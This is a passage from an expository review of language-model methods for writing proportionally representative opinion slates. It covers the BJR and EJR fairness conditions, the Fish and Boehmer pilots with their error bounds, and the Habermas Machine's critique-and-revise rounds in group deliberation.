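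Adding up each person's ratings gives shared text an advantage that grows with the size of the slate. Suppose five people fill a slate of five statements. If each person contributes their own statement, rating it 6 and the others 0, each person's total is 6. If the slate instead holds five shared statements that everyone rates 2 ("moderately" on the scale that Fish and colleagues use), each person's total is 10.

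Adding ratings also makes the result depend on how the scale is numbered. If the top rating in the two-person example counted as 5 instead of 3, EJR would require the specific slate, even though neither person had changed their mind. BJR depends only on the order of the levels, so renumbering them changes nothing. But it assumes a level means the same thing for everyone. A participant who never gives more than a 4 cannot join a claim at level 5 or 6, no matter how well a statement suits them.

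### What the case for specificity assumes

BJR favours the specific slate because it treats each statement as a whole viewpoint and represents each person by a single statement. This suits a slate meant to show what different people think about a congestion charge better than it suits a list of measures. A resident who wants more buses, an exemption for nurses and wider cycle lanes would do better with two of these on the slate than with one, and adding up the resident's ratings would reflect that. Fish and colleagues accept that other choices would have been reasonable.

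The size of the quota also matters, because BJR protects specific text only where a quota-sized group agrees on it. In the two-person example, each person can claim a statement alone. If the slate had only one place, the quota would be 2, and a shared statement or either person's own would satisfy BJR.

In the 2025 extension, Boehmer and colleagues show that a further assumption can remove the need to choose between BJR and adding. The assumption is that any two statements can be joined into one whose length is the sum of their lengths and which every participant rates at least as high as the two ratings added together. The version of BJR for word limits then implies a form of EJR. They consider the assumption natural if ratings add up.

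But it would reverse the result of the two-person example. If the two shared statements were joined into one that fills the slate, it would be worth 4 to each person, and both could then object to the specific slate at θ = 4. The case for specificity therefore depends on whether two bland sentences satisfy a person twice as much as one. They probably don't if the rating measures how completely a text captures a person's view, because a participant who gives V a 5 has little reason to give a 10 to V followed by another bland sentence.

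BJR can also accept a slate that PJR, one of the older conditions, rejects. Another of Fish and colleagues' examples has six people and four places, so the quota is 1.5. Three people all approve of two statements, α and α′, and two of them also approve of α⁻. The other three each approve of only their own statement. The slate consists of α⁻ and the three personal statements. Two people get α⁻, one gets a statement they dislike, and the other three get their own. BJR accepts this slate because one dissatisfied person is fewer than 1.5. PJR rejects it because the first three people are half of the participants, which entitles them to two of the four places, but only one statement on the slate is liked by any of them.

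### Why the group needs a common level

It may seem arbitrary that a group can object only if all its members are below the same level θ. A stronger condition would let a group object whenever each member prefers some other statement to their own. Fish and colleagues show that no slate may satisfy it. Their example has six people in two separate groups of three, and three places on the slate. In each group, the preferences form a circle:

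| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Second person | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Third person | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Neither group values the other's statements. With only three places, one group gets at most one statement it values. If that statement is a, the second person has a statement they rate at most 1 and the third has one they rate 0. Both prefer b, and two people are enough to meet the quota. If the statement is b or c, another pair has the same kind of objection. Under BJR, the second and third person can claim b only at level 1, the lower of their two ratings for b. If the second person gets a, they already have a statement at that level, so the claim fails.

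Boehmer and colleagues add that even deciding whether a slate could satisfy the stronger condition is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting* (2026) uses a different relaxation, the approximate core, which keeps the individual comparisons but lets a group object only if the group exceeds its proportional size by a given factor.

### When the model cannot read everyone

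Process 1 begins with a generative query about all n participants. The prompt has to describe each person's views, which can easily take hundreds of tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) per person. GPT-4o, the model used in the 2024 pilot, could take in at most 128,000 tokens. Fish and colleagues therefore asked what happens if a generative query can cover only t people at a time.

If t is slightly below the quota, no process can guarantee BJR, however many queries it makes. With 100 participants and five places, the quota is 20, and the proof applies at t = 16. In the counterexample, everyone likes one popular statement, and every set of up to 16 people also has a narrow statement that only they like. When asked about 16 people, the model can correctly return their narrow statement, because they like it as much as the popular one. Five narrow statements cover at most 80 people.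 The remaining 20 are enough to meet the quota, but they like nothing on the slate, even though they would all accept the popular statement.

If t equals the quota, a guarantee is possible but impractical. Querying every possible group of 20 can replace a query about everyone, but 100 people form about 5 × 10²⁰ such groups.

Larger prompts do not solve the problem in the worst case. Fish and colleagues prove that if each query covers an eighth of the participants, any process needs at least (2/k) × e^(n/12k) generative queries. For 4,000 participants and ten places, that is about 60 trillion queries, even though each query covers 500 people, more than the quota of 400.

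The proof again uses narrow statements to keep queries from finding popular ones. Suppose the 4,000 people are split at random into five camps of about 800, and each camp has a statement that all its members like. Suppose also that every set of 200 people has narrow statements that only they like. A query about 500 people includes only about 100 from each camp, so a narrow statement can please 200 of them while a camp's statement pleases about 100. Ten narrow statements cover at most 2,000 people. That leaves at least 2,000 people across five camps, so at least one camp has 400 or more people who like none of the ten statements.

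Fish and colleagues call these cases contrived because they require a huge number of statements, each pleasing an arbitrary set of people and nobody else. Real opinions have more structure, which the researchers measure with the VC dimension, a concept from machine learning theory. It is the size d of the largest group of people in which every possible subset has a statement that its members, and no one else in the group, rate at or above some level.

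For example, suppose people disagree only about the size of the charge, and each likes amounts close to their own ideal. With two people, there can be one amount that pleases both, another that pleases only the first, another that pleases only the second, and another that pleases neither. But if three people want £2, £8 and £15, any amount that pleases the first and third also pleases the second. The VC dimension is therefore 2. If opinions vary along three such scales, it is 4.

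If d is finite, the model can work from a random sample. In each round, the modified process draws a new sample of participants and has the model write a statement for those in it who still need one. It then uses discriminative queries, which concern one person at a time, to find the people in the full population who like the statement most. To allow for sampling error, it removes slightly fewer people per round than the quota, for example 18% of the participants instead of 20% when there are five statements. The 10% who remain after five rounds are too few to form a quota-sized group, and they fill the free places in the five existing groups.

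This satisfies BJR with probability at least 1 − δ if the sample size is of the order of k⁴ × (d + log(k/δ)). The formula does not include the number of participants, so a national consultation does not need a larger sample than a city one. But for five statements, d = 4 and a one-in-a-million risk of failure, the version in the proof gives a sample of about 190,000 people, multiplied by an unspecified constant. The theorem does not show that a sample small enough to fit in one prompt would be enough.

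*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) arrives at smaller numbers of people for a related task. Its system simulates individual people and selects a few to inform a chatbot's answer, instead of having a model write a statement for each group. The researchers consider generative queries too slow for a live chatbot because each takes many model calls. For ten answers, a population of 8 billion, a 5% risk of failure and a margin of 3 percentage points, their formula gives about 16,000 people. The paper reports roughly 9,000, which fits a margin of 4 points. With the 3-point margin, a group needs 13% of the population instead of 10% to claim one answer. The result also loosens the promised level of satisfaction and assumes that a shared map of opinions captures everyone's preferences.

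### A word budget instead of a fixed number

Boehmer and colleagues limit the slate to B words in total instead of fixing the number of statements. Their conference slides summarise the aim as letting x% of the users control about x% of the words. A group can claim a statement of c words if it has at least c × n/B members, rounded up. As before, each statement represents as many people as its length requires. If a group is large enough to claim a statement that all its members rate θ or higher, at least one of them must be assigned a statement they rate θ or higher.

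The researchers explain the need for balance with nine people who hold opinion X and one who holds the opposite. Suppose each side has a perfect statement that takes up a tenth of the budget. A slate with one of each leaves nobody dissatisfied, so it passes a version of the condition without balance. But a reader might conclude from the two equally long statements that opinion was evenly split. With balance, text for X must fill nine tenths of the budget, so a 100-word slate would have 90 words for X and 10 for the other side. The minority keeps its statement but cannot take up more space than its numbers justify. In the congestion-charge case, the supporters would control 60 words and the opponents 40.

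The generative query now takes a group, a rating level and a maximum length, and returns the statement that the most people in the group rate at that level or higher. The process starts at the top level and tries different lengths. When a statement has at least as many supporters as its length requires, the process adds it to the slate and removes that many of them. When it finds no more such statements, it moves down a level.

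### What errors do to the guarantee

Boehmer and colleagues also drop the assumption of perfect queries. They describe a model's mistakes with four numbers:

| Error | What goes wrong | What the guarantee loses |
|---|---|---|
| β | A predicted rating is up to β levels too high or too low | 2β rating levels |
| δ | People rate the generated statement up to δ levels below the level requested | δ rating levels |
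| γ | The statement has only a fraction γ of the supporters that the best one would have | The group must be 1/γ times as large |
| μ | The model considers only statements up to a fraction μ of the allowed length | The group must be 1/μ times as large |

The prediction error counts twice because the process may underestimate how much a group's members like a statement, passing over it until a lower level, and then overestimate how much a person likes the statement they get. The researchers included μ because GPT-4o often wrote fewer words than the limit allowed.

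Their theorem combines these losses to show that the process satisfies the condition up to (2β + δ, 1/(γμ)). This means a group has a valid objection only if it is at least 1/(γμ) times the usual size and every member's statement is more than 2β + δ levels below θ. The process can be run without knowing how large the errors are.

Suppose ratings run from 1 to 6, β and δ are both 1, and γ and μ are both 0.8. The allowance is then three levels, and groups must be 1/0.64, or about 1.56, times as large. In the drug-review tests, a group would need 16 people instead of ten to claim a 20-word statement. If all 16 would rate some such statement 6, the theorem guarantees that at least one of them gets a statement they rate 3 or higher. That is a weak guarantee for errors that do not seem extreme. Because β limits the largest error rather than the average, a few badly mispredicted people can weaken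 the guarantee for everyone. At β = 2.5, the guarantee excludes no rating on a six-level scale.

Most of this loss would remain even with a better algorithm. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no process can improve on 2β + δ with queries this inaccurate. For group size, they prove a lower limit of (1/μ) × w/(wγ + 1), where w is the number of statements on the slate. With γ = 0.8 and μ = 1, this limit is 1.00 for five statements and about 1.18 for 20, while the process guarantees 1.25. The gap closes as slates get longer.

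These are worst-case results. The researchers also simulated 60 participants with random positions on five issues, which let them calculate perfect answers and add errors deliberately. All versions of the process did much better than the theorem guarantees. The version that could add only statements covering all five issues had substantial violations even with small errors, while versions that could vary the length were more robust to errors.

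### Groups that the guarantee leaves out

A group smaller than the quota is not guaranteed a statement, even if its members agree completely and every query is answered perfectly. If the congestion-charge process returns two statements, the quota is five, one more than the number of opponents. Process 1 first chooses M, the statement with the best fifth-highest rating, and removes five supporters. This leaves one supporter and the four opponents, so the fifth-highest rating is now the lowest. M and D each have a lowest rating of 1 in this group, so the process chooses V. The resulting slate of M and V satisfies BJR, although V is vague and has replaced D.

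A third statement would fix this, because the four would then meet the quota and any slate without D would fail. In general, a minority with a share p of the participants needs a slate of at least 1/p statements. The eight people in the abortion pilot who preferred a first-trimester rule would have needed a slate of 13. Longer slates take more effort to read and may be harder to get right. In Kraiczy and colleagues' tests, slates met their condition on a smaller share of questions as they grew from three answers to ten. Kraiczy and colleagues suspect that prediction errors matter more when the groups are smaller.

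A word budget makes the cut-off less abrupt. The four opponents would control 40% of the words no matter how many statements the slate contained, and even one person in ten could claim ten words of a 100-word slate. But a smaller group gets a shorter text, which leaves less room for reasons or conditions.

Reaching the quota does not guarantee every member a good statement either. BJR is satisfied once one person in the group has a statement at level θ. Suppose there are 100 participants and five statements, and exactly 20 people would give D a 6. The condition allows 19 of them to get statements they rate 1. If 30 people would give D a 6, at most 19 of them can get statements they rate lower, because 20 such people could object. At least 11 must therefore get a statement they rate 6. As a group grows beyond the quota, more of its members are guaranteed such a statement.

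The group must also agree on a statement, and the members of an opinion cluster may not. Suppose an analyst finds a cluster of 20 opponents of the charge among 100 participants. Half would accept the charge once the buses run, and the other half never would. If the best statement for all 20 is "No charge this year", and they rate it 4, together they can claim only level 4. Neither half can claim its own more specific statement at level 6 unless enough people outside the cluster would also rate it 6.

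However, BJR can also protect a group whose members don't form a cluster. Shop owners who fear losing customers and commuters with no bus may write very different texts and land far apart on the opinion map, but BJR protects them together if enough of them would give D a 6.

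## How well did proportional slates represent people when tested?

BJR covers every statement someone could write, so no experiment can confirm that a slate satisfies it. Researchers can instead ask people to rate the slate, count how many are poorly matched, and look for other statements that a large group would have preferred. Fish and colleagues did all three in their August 2024 pilot on abortion policy.

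### The abortion pilot

The researchers recruited 110 US residents for each of two surveys. They removed people who had evidently used a chatbot or made almost no effort, then kept 100 for each survey, balanced by gender and by vote in the 2020 presidential election. The process generated five statements from the first group's opinions. The second group rated those statements from 0 to 6, along with five from a simpler method.

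For that baseline, GPT-4o read the first group's complete answers in a single prompt and wrote five beliefs that Americans might hold, each worded so that as many people as possible would agree with it. The prompt did not ask for a proportional slate.

Software then assigned the second group to the statements, 20 people to each, so that the average rating was as high as possible. It did this separately for the two slates.

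| | Generated slate | Single-prompt baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Matched statement captures view "exceptionally" (6) | 54 people | 50 people |
| "Excellently" (5) | 30 people | 28 people |
| Less than "well" (below 3) | 1 person | 3 people |
| Mean rating | 5.31 | 5.15 |

The generated slate did slightly better at every level. With it, 84 people reached the top two levels, against 78 with the other slate, and the mean was 0.16 of a step higher on the scale. If those counts had come from two separate samples of 100, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.5 people, so a gap of six could easily be chance. The comparison is more precise than that because the same people rated both slates, but each method produced only one slate on one topic. A second run would have drawn different features and neighbours, and nobody knows how much its score would have varied.

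One prompt to the same model did almost as well, so the result supports the slate more strongly than the elaborate process used to produce it.

### How matching flatters a slate

People rated the statements matched to them 5.31 out of 6 on average, but their average rating across all ten statements was only 2.74. Part of the difference comes from matching each person to a statement after seeing their ratings.

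If people chose whole-number ratings from 0 to 6 uniformly at random for five statements, the average rating would be 3, but each person's highest rating would average about 5.3. Requiring 20 people per statement would lower the second figure a little. The mean rating of matched statements could therefore be high even if the statements had nothing to do with anyone's opinions.

The real ratings were far from random. People matched to the anti-abortion statement were very critical of the three that favoured legal abortion. Those three also received similar ratings from the same people, so they did not give each person three independent chances of a good match. With three rolls of the die instead of five, the average highest rating falls to 4.7. The comparison with the baseline is more informative than the 5.31 alone because people were matched to statements in the same way for both slates,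 although a slate with more varied statements may benefit more from matching.

The matching suits a test of BJR, which requires only that some balanced assignment leave no large group with a valid objection. It is less suited to finding out whether people feel represented, because participants rated statements one at a time and the software assigned each person a representative statement afterwards.

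### How concrete the statements were

Three of the five statements favour legal abortion in nearly interchangeable terms. One calls abortion "a healthcare decision between a woman and her doctor, free from political interference", another calls it "essential healthcare", and the third says society should keep abortions "safe, legal, and accessible". The fourth says abortion should be "illegal in most cases and only allowed under specific circumstances". The fifth rejects abortion as birth control but allows exceptions, including rape or incest "within an early timeframe".

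All five statements have substantive content, since some participants plainly rejected them, but they are imprecise as policy. The statements in favour of legal abortion neither give a time limit nor rule one out. The fourth doesn't say which specific circumstances it means, and the fifth doesn't give a number of weeks.

The baseline is more definite on these points. Under one of its statements, abortion would be legal "at all stages of pregnancy"; under another, only up to a point such as the first or second trimester; and under a third, it would be illegal in all cases. The generated slate contains none of these three rules, probably in part because of the instruction to leave out fundamental disagreements. Supporters of legal abortion who disagree about late terminations can all accept a text that doesn't mention that issue.

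The slate with fewer legal details also had slightly higher ratings. But the slates divided their places differently too, so this is not evidence that people prefer less detail. The generated slate gave three of its five places to legal abortion, while the baseline gave two, plus one to the time limit. In a 2024 Pew Research Center poll, 63% of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases, which is close to three fifths.

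Fish and colleagues also compared the division with the people who had supplied the opinions. They sorted those 100 participants by which of five example statements each had rated highest, splitting ties:

| Favourite example | People | Closest generated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of legal abortion as a woman's choice | 59.7 | Three |
| Legal only in cases such as rape, incest or danger to life | 17.0 | One |
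| Illegal because it takes a human life | 15.0 | One |
| Legal in the first trimester, restricted afterwards | 8.3 | None |

The 15 people in the third row were below the quota of 20 but still got a statement close to their position, which may be because the neighbouring group supported it too. A draft that opposes abortion but allows some exceptions can attract both people who want a ban and people who want abortion to be legal on a few grounds, and together these groups easily exceed 20. Such a draft includes the stricter group's moral argument, including the claim that human life is sacred from conception, but does not call for a complete ban.

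### Who still had an objection

Fish and colleagues looked for lost views by testing each slate against the other. They counted how many people could jointly object to their matches on one slate by citing a statement from the other. A group of twenty would have been enough to show that the matching failed BJR.

For the generated slate, the largest such group had five people. They gave a rating of 6 to the baseline's statement calling for criminalisation in all cases, and rated their own statement lower. For the baseline, the largest group had nine people, who preferred a generated statement in favour of legal abortion. Both groups were well below the quota.

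The five are the clearest sign in this pilot that a minority position did not reach the slate intact. How much they lost is uncertain, because a person who rated their own statement 5 would count as having an objection at level 6. They may have found the anti-abortion statement excellent apart from its exceptions, or they may have been matched to a statement they disliked.

A simpler count, of everyone who rated an alternative higher than their match by any amount, gives a similar result. At most six people in the new sample preferred any single baseline statement to their match on the generated slate. This was also true of the baseline's statement about a time limit, the position of the eight people in the table above. In the other direction, as many as 12 people preferred a single generated statement to their match on the baseline.

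These checks can reveal a violation but can't rule one out, because each slate was tested against only five alternatives. Twenty people might have agreed on a statement that appeared on neither slate. Because GPT-4o wrote both slates, an argument it tends to omit could be missing from both.

### The earlier pilot on chatbots

Fish and colleagues ran an earlier pilot in November 2023 on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, and 93 of 100 people felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented. The two pilots used different topics, versions of the process and rating scales, so the fall from 93 to 84 doesn't mean that the process got worse. The first scale had five levels and the second had seven, four of them running from "well" to "exceptionally". If "well" is enough, the abortion slate represented 99 of 100 people.

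The chatbot pilot asked for statements that gave the most important rule for personalisation, a short reason and an example. This format encourages substantive content because participants can reject a rule. The slate covered privacy and data security, users' control and truthfulness. As in the later pilot, a new group of 100 people rated the statements and software matched 20 of them to each statement, but the group had no rival slate to rate.

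Seven people gave their matched statement a lower rating, and the researchers read their explanations. Four did not trust companies to respect privacy choices or keep data safe. Three thought the benefits of using all available data outweighed the privacy risks. At least three doubted that a chatbot could recognise the truth. Some of these objections conflict, so one extra statement would not have satisfied all seven, and BJR guarantees nothing for a group this small. But distrust of companies, which the 93% figure alone would not have shown, is a specific argument about whether a privacy rule can work at all.

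### Predicted ratings and unusual views

People rated the finished slates, but the process had chosen the statements using predicted ratings. Fish and colleagues tested these predictions on the five example statements in the abortion survey. They hid one of a participant's ratings, gave GPT-4o that person's written answers and other four ratings with explanations, and had it predict the hidden rating. Repeating this for all 100 people and all five statements gave 500 predictions.

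The model's average error in predicting ratings was 0.93 on the seven-level scale. Because the process depends on the order of ratings, the researchers also compared pairs of predictions whose true ratings differed. The model put 86.7% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 83.3% of the time for two people rating the same statement and 87.4% for one person rating two statements, so its accuracy did not come only from identifying popular statements or generous raters. It seldom reversed a pair whose true ratings were more than one level apart.

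This is good accuracy for the purpose, but the test used example statements that GPT-4o had written to express widely held views in broadly appealing terms. The gap for isolated opinions in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* is a reason to expect lower accuracy in predicting support for rare arguments.

Even errors that affect everyone equally would do more harm to small groups. Suppose a statement needs 20 supporters, and 22 of 100 participants would rate D, the "buses first" statement, 6. If three of the 22 wrote so little about buses that the model gives equal odds to a 6 and a 0, the process records the average, 3. That leaves only 19 predicted ratings of 6, so D's 20th-highest predicted rating falls to 3, assuming no one else's is higher. A vague draft with a predicted rating of 4 from everyone would then win the place. A statement with 60 supporters could lose 40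 of them in this way and still have 20.

Errors can also help a small group. If the model overestimates how much outsiders like the group's statement, the statement might win a place on the slate, but some of the people assigned to it would not agree with it.

### PROSE against one statement per cluster

In 2025, Boehmer and colleagues compared PROSE, their system for writing slates with a word limit, with several simpler methods. The most useful comparison is with the method that divides people into clusters and writes one statement for each, because it also gives every group a share of the words and uses the same drafting prompt. If PROSE did no better than this method, there would be little reason to generate many drafts and select among them.

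Three of the four tests used 80 online drug reviews each, two with reviews of a birth control pill and one with reviews of a weight-loss drug. The original reviews were too one-sided, with over 70% of the weight-loss reviews giving 9 or 10 out of 10, so the researchers balanced them by star rating. One birth control set had equal numbers at every rating from 1 to 10, and the other had only very low, middling and very high ratings. The fourth test used comments by 41 participants in a Polis deliberation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The researchers chose participants whose suggestions overlapped.

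GPT-4o scored from 1 to 6 how well each person's assigned statement captured their text. No reviewer or resident rated the slates. The table lists PROSE's figure first and the cluster system's second.

| Data | Mean score | 25th percentile | Sampled statements that violate BJR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings | 3.42 v 3.14 | 3.00 v 2.30 | 19% v 30% |
| Birth control, selected ratings | 3.87 v 3.28 | 3.12 v 2.80 | 14% v 23% |
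| Weight-loss drug | 3.39 v 3.02 | 3.00 v 2.00 | 10% v 17% |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 v 2.79 | 3.00 v 2.00 | 5% v 37% |

PROSE had the higher mean in all four comparisons, by 0.28 to 0.75 points. All four differences were significant at the 5% level, though the smallest only barely (p = 0.041). In two other comparisons on the weight-loss data, PROSE did not differ significantly from a version of itself that returned five statements of any length (p = 0.224), or from a prompt that gave the model the topic but no reviews (p = 0.053). The model came this close without reading anyone's opinion, which suggests that either these reviews were predictable or the scorer gave high scores too easily.

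The five-statement version is the closest match in these tests to the abortion pilot's process. Its slates were two to three times as long as the others, but it scored below the cluster system on three of the four datasets.

The 25th percentile is more informative than the mean about people whom a slate serves badly, because a quarter of the participants scored at or below it. On the scorer's scale, a 2 means the person would at best slightly agree with the statement, while a 3 means the statement captures most of the details of their opinion, with some omissions or contradictions. On the weight-loss and Bowling Green data, PROSE raised the 25th percentile from 2 to 3. Boehmer and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that PROSE represents minority opinions effectively. The result is consistent with that but doesn't establish it, because the worst-served quarter may include members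 of a large group who got a poor statement, while both methods may have served a small, united minority well.

The violation rates probably favour PROSE over a system that had never seen the test statements, because PROSE had already had the chance to select them. The researchers drew 100 statements from those PROSE had generated during its own run, then checked how many would give a large enough group a valid objection. Even so, the scorer found violations in all four of PROSE's slates, so the theoretical guarantee did not hold exactly under the assignments PROSE made.

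PROSE also had the advantage of generating many drafts and keeping the best, while the cluster system wrote one per cluster. Testing a cluster system that writes several drafts per cluster would show how much of the gain comes from proportional selection and how much from the extra drafts. The scoring, however, put PROSE at a disadvantage. PROSE was scored on its own assignments, whereas the two single-prompt baselines were given the best possible matching under the final scores. The same matching would typically have raised PROSE's mean by about 15%, which suggests how much it can inflate a slate's score.

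### A model as the judge

GPT-4o wrote the drafts, predicted the ratings that decided the selection, and gave the final scores. To keep the scoring separate from the selection, Boehmer and colleagues wrote a different prompt for the scoring, which had the model first list what a statement omitted or contradicted.

Both prompts were tested against real votes from the full Bowling Green deliberation. The test covered 51 people who had cast enough votes, using five comments each person had approved and five they had rejected. Both prompts gave the approved comments a higher average score for 84% of the people (confidence interval 72.5% to 92.1%). For four people, neither prompt scored the approved comments higher. The results show that the scores contain information about real preferences, but this test is easier than scoring a single statement because averaging over five comments hides many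 individual errors.

The finished slates also differed in how specific they were and which subjects they covered, which the scores don't measure. For Bowling Green, PROSE wrote 19 short statements, six of them about traffic. One of the six was "Bowling Green desperately needs better traffic solutions", which hardly any resident could reject. The cluster system wrote only eight statements, but one was a request for a traffic circle on Fairview Avenue at Kereiakes Park, which a city engineer could act on. PROSE covered more subjects, including school bullying, animal cruelty and arts funding, while the cluster system included complaints about landlords and illegal parking that PROSE left out.

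Boehmer and colleagues explain why PROSE's slates break into fragments. The system starts by requiring very high predicted ratings. A long statement for a whole camp usually falls just short, because a few members disagree with a detail. The system then selects a shorter statement that suits part of the camp very well and removes its supporters from the pool. When the system later lowers the rating threshold, too few supporters remain to justify the long statement's length. The same then happens with the rest of the camp.

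The smallest groups get very little text. Each Bowling Green participant's share of the slate was four words, the length of "Fund arts education now." That demand is clear, and a method that selected only for broad agreement might well have dropped it. The birth control slate, however, ends with the single word "Disappointing", which shows that someone was unhappy but not why.

### From coverage to influence

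A more recent paper, *Habermolt* (2026), describes a public platform on which AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. It tests delegation to them, which raises the separate problem of whether an agent argues as its user would.

*Rules Before Oracles* (2026), a study of how to choose the arguments that participants in a deliberative poll read, distinguishes how many of the reasons in circulation appear on a slate from how much of the available endorsement the slate captures. A slate can include every reason and still contain nothing that anyone adopted. The abortion pilot did well on endorsement, since real people rated whole statements and most found one that fitted. It did less well on the range of positions, because three places went to almost the same text. PROSE's slates had a wider range, but the evidence that people would endorse them comes from a model.

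Neither kind of test measured influence on a decision. Participants in the abortion survey were told that the summaries would help researchers and policymakers understand public opinion, but the researchers measured how well the text fitted that opinion, not what any policymaker did with it. The Bowling Green slates came from published data, and Boehmer and colleagues intend their system to inform decisions at most. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), an overview of mathematical tools for democratic processes, lists how participants learn and persuade among the topics such tools leave unexplored. In the pilots, participants rated statements on their own, so those in a minority had no chance to change anyone's mind.

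Researchers could test influence by giving officials slates made by different methods and comparing what they decide. In the congestion-charge case, the council would learn from a slate with three copies of M and two of D that six people want the charge now and four want the buses first. If the council follows the larger number, it will introduce the charge now, even though the four have their statement on the slate.

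## What happens in a critique-and-revise round?

A critique round lets participants ask for changes to a draft, which they could not do in the pilots of proportional slates. Most of the evidence on such rounds comes from the Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

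Each participant gives opinions and critiques to the system privately, and learns what the others think only from the drafts the system writes.

### The procedure

A group usually has five members and discusses three questions in about an hour. For each question, the steps are:

1. Each participant has five minutes to write an opinion in private. In the experiments, opinions averaged 65 words and usually gave a position and a reason for it.
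2. A language model with 70 billion parameters reads all the opinions and writes 16 drafts.
3. A smaller model, the reward model, predicts how each participant would rank the 16 drafts.
4. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks one draft. The system runs this simulated election four times, with new drafts each time, to get four finalists.
5. The participants rate the finalists for agreement and quality and rank them. The same voting rule picks the winner.
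6. Each participant writes a private critique of the winner.
7. The model writes new drafts from the opinions, the winner and the critiques, and simulated elections choose the finalists again.
8. The participants rate and rank the new finalists. They then choose between the winner of the first vote and the winner of the second.

The reward model learned from earlier participants' rankings. The researchers split each ranking into pairs and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives every draft a score for each person. If two drafts have scores a and b, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%.

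The writing model and the reward model both take a participant's critique as input. The writing model may change the text in response, and the reward model may change its prediction of how that participant will rank the drafts. An objection, like an opinion, can therefore be lost in drafting or in selection.

In the congestion-charge case, suppose V (balance both aims) wins the first vote and the four opponents object that it does not mention buses. One new draft would start the charge on the day the new bus lines open. Another would have the city balance mobility and clean air, "including through better buses". Both drafts address the objection, but only the first commits the city to anything. If the six supporters prefer the second draft and the four opponents prefer the first, the second wins a direct vote six to four.

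Tessler and colleagues report in their 2026 assessment of the system that the simulated election contributed more to participants' endorsement than any other component. If this is also true after the critiques, an objection may help its author more by changing which draft is selected than by changing what the model writes. The experiments compared versions with and without the critiques as a whole, so they do not separate the two effects.

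### A session on compulsory voting

In one session in the 2024 paper's supplementary materials, five people discussed whether voting should be compulsory. Each of the four finalist statements came from a different version of the system, with or without fine-tuning and with or without the simulated election. The full version wrote the winning statement, which acknowledged that compulsory voting might have benefits but mostly argued against it. The statement also proposed that the government should invest in ways to raise turnout without coercion, which none of the five had suggested.

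The participants then wrote their critiques, and the system produced four new statements. All four changed only minor details of the first winner, and the objections did not change its position. By the end, four of the five participants agreed that the government should not fine people for not voting. The fifth still dissented but had stopped contributing during the critique stage, so the round could not help the person with the most to object to.

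Many participants also ask for very little in their critiques. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) prints a few examples from the Habermas Machine's data. In one discussion about a tax on wealth above £10 million, a participant had written that the tax should not be so high that it drives rich people away. Their critique was that the group opinion matched this view and that 1% seemed a fair figure. Another participant agreed that some tax should be mandatory but repeated, "as I said earlier", that rich people would leave if it was too severe. A third simply agreed "one hundred per cent" that primary school pupils should not have to pass a test. These examples are not a representative sample, but they show that critiques can express approval or repeat earlier points as well as raise objections.

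Critiques that approve of something specific may still be useful. If one participant writes that a 1% tax is fair, the model may keep that figure even when another participant's objection would otherwise lead it to write "a modest tax".

### Do participants prefer the revised text?

Tessler and colleagues ran the full procedure with three main cohorts, totaling 1,692 people in 349 groups, who completed 1,047 discussions. When participants chose between the two winners, they preferred the revised statement in 68% of cases in the first cohort (confidence interval 66% to 71%), 64% in the second (62% to 66%) and 66% in the third (64% to 69%). The preference remained when the researchers controlled for statement length.

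About a third of the choices still went to the original. The percentages pool everyone's choices, so they do not show whether the choices for the original came from dissenters whose objections had failed or from majority members who disliked a concession. In a group of five, a revision that pleased four people and annoyed the fifth would count as an 80% success. People could also prefer the revision even if both texts were vague.

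The two-thirds preference may have a simpler explanation. Participants always saw the revised statement after they had spent time criticising the first one, and people tend to value things more when they have worked for them. To test this, Tessler and colleagues recruited another 245 people in 50 groups. They all wrote critiques, then rated and ranked new statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had been given the critiques.

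Participants ranked statements higher when they came from the version of the system given the critiques, and the difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for length. Both kinds of statement came after the same work, so effort and timing can't explain the difference. The critiques must have contained information that the system used.

The effect seems smaller than the raw percentages suggest. The researchers report a coefficient of 0.34. If this is in log-odds, like the coefficients in their comparison with human mediators, it multiplies the odds of a better ranking by about 1.4, which would raise an even chance to 58%. The figures for the three main cohorts were 64% to 68%. Effort and timing may therefore account for part of the two-thirds preference, but the gap is only suggestive because different people took part and the two comparisons are not identical.

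Even with this control, the system may do better simply because a critique is a second piece of writing by the same person and gives it more information about each participant. Researchers could test this by asking people for a second paragraph on the topic before they see any draft. If statements written with the extra paragraph did as well as those written with critiques, the benefit would come from the additional information and not from the chance to object.

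### The comparison with human mediators

The paper also reports that participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, by 56% to 44%. This result applies only to first drafts, because the experiment had no critique phase for either.

The researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but they received training in writing group statements. They also earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred, and these bonuses could raise their pay by about half. In each discussion, the other participants compared one statement by the mediator with one by the machine. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words on average against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

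A panel of 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions also rated the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, which is the quality that matters most to a dissenter.

A commentary in Communications of the ACM discusses whether people judge the same words differently when a machine wrote them. According to the commentary, people may be less willing to endorse offers from machines than from humans. If so, the 56% would understate the quality of the machine's text. But the commentary also describes a risk that participants could come to see the machine as the solution to political disagreement, which would raise the figure. Giving two groups the same statement, and telling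 one that a human wrote it and the other that a machine did, would show which effect is stronger.

### Did the text change, or did the critics?

A dissenter who likes the revised statement better may have got what they asked for. They may also have changed their mind.

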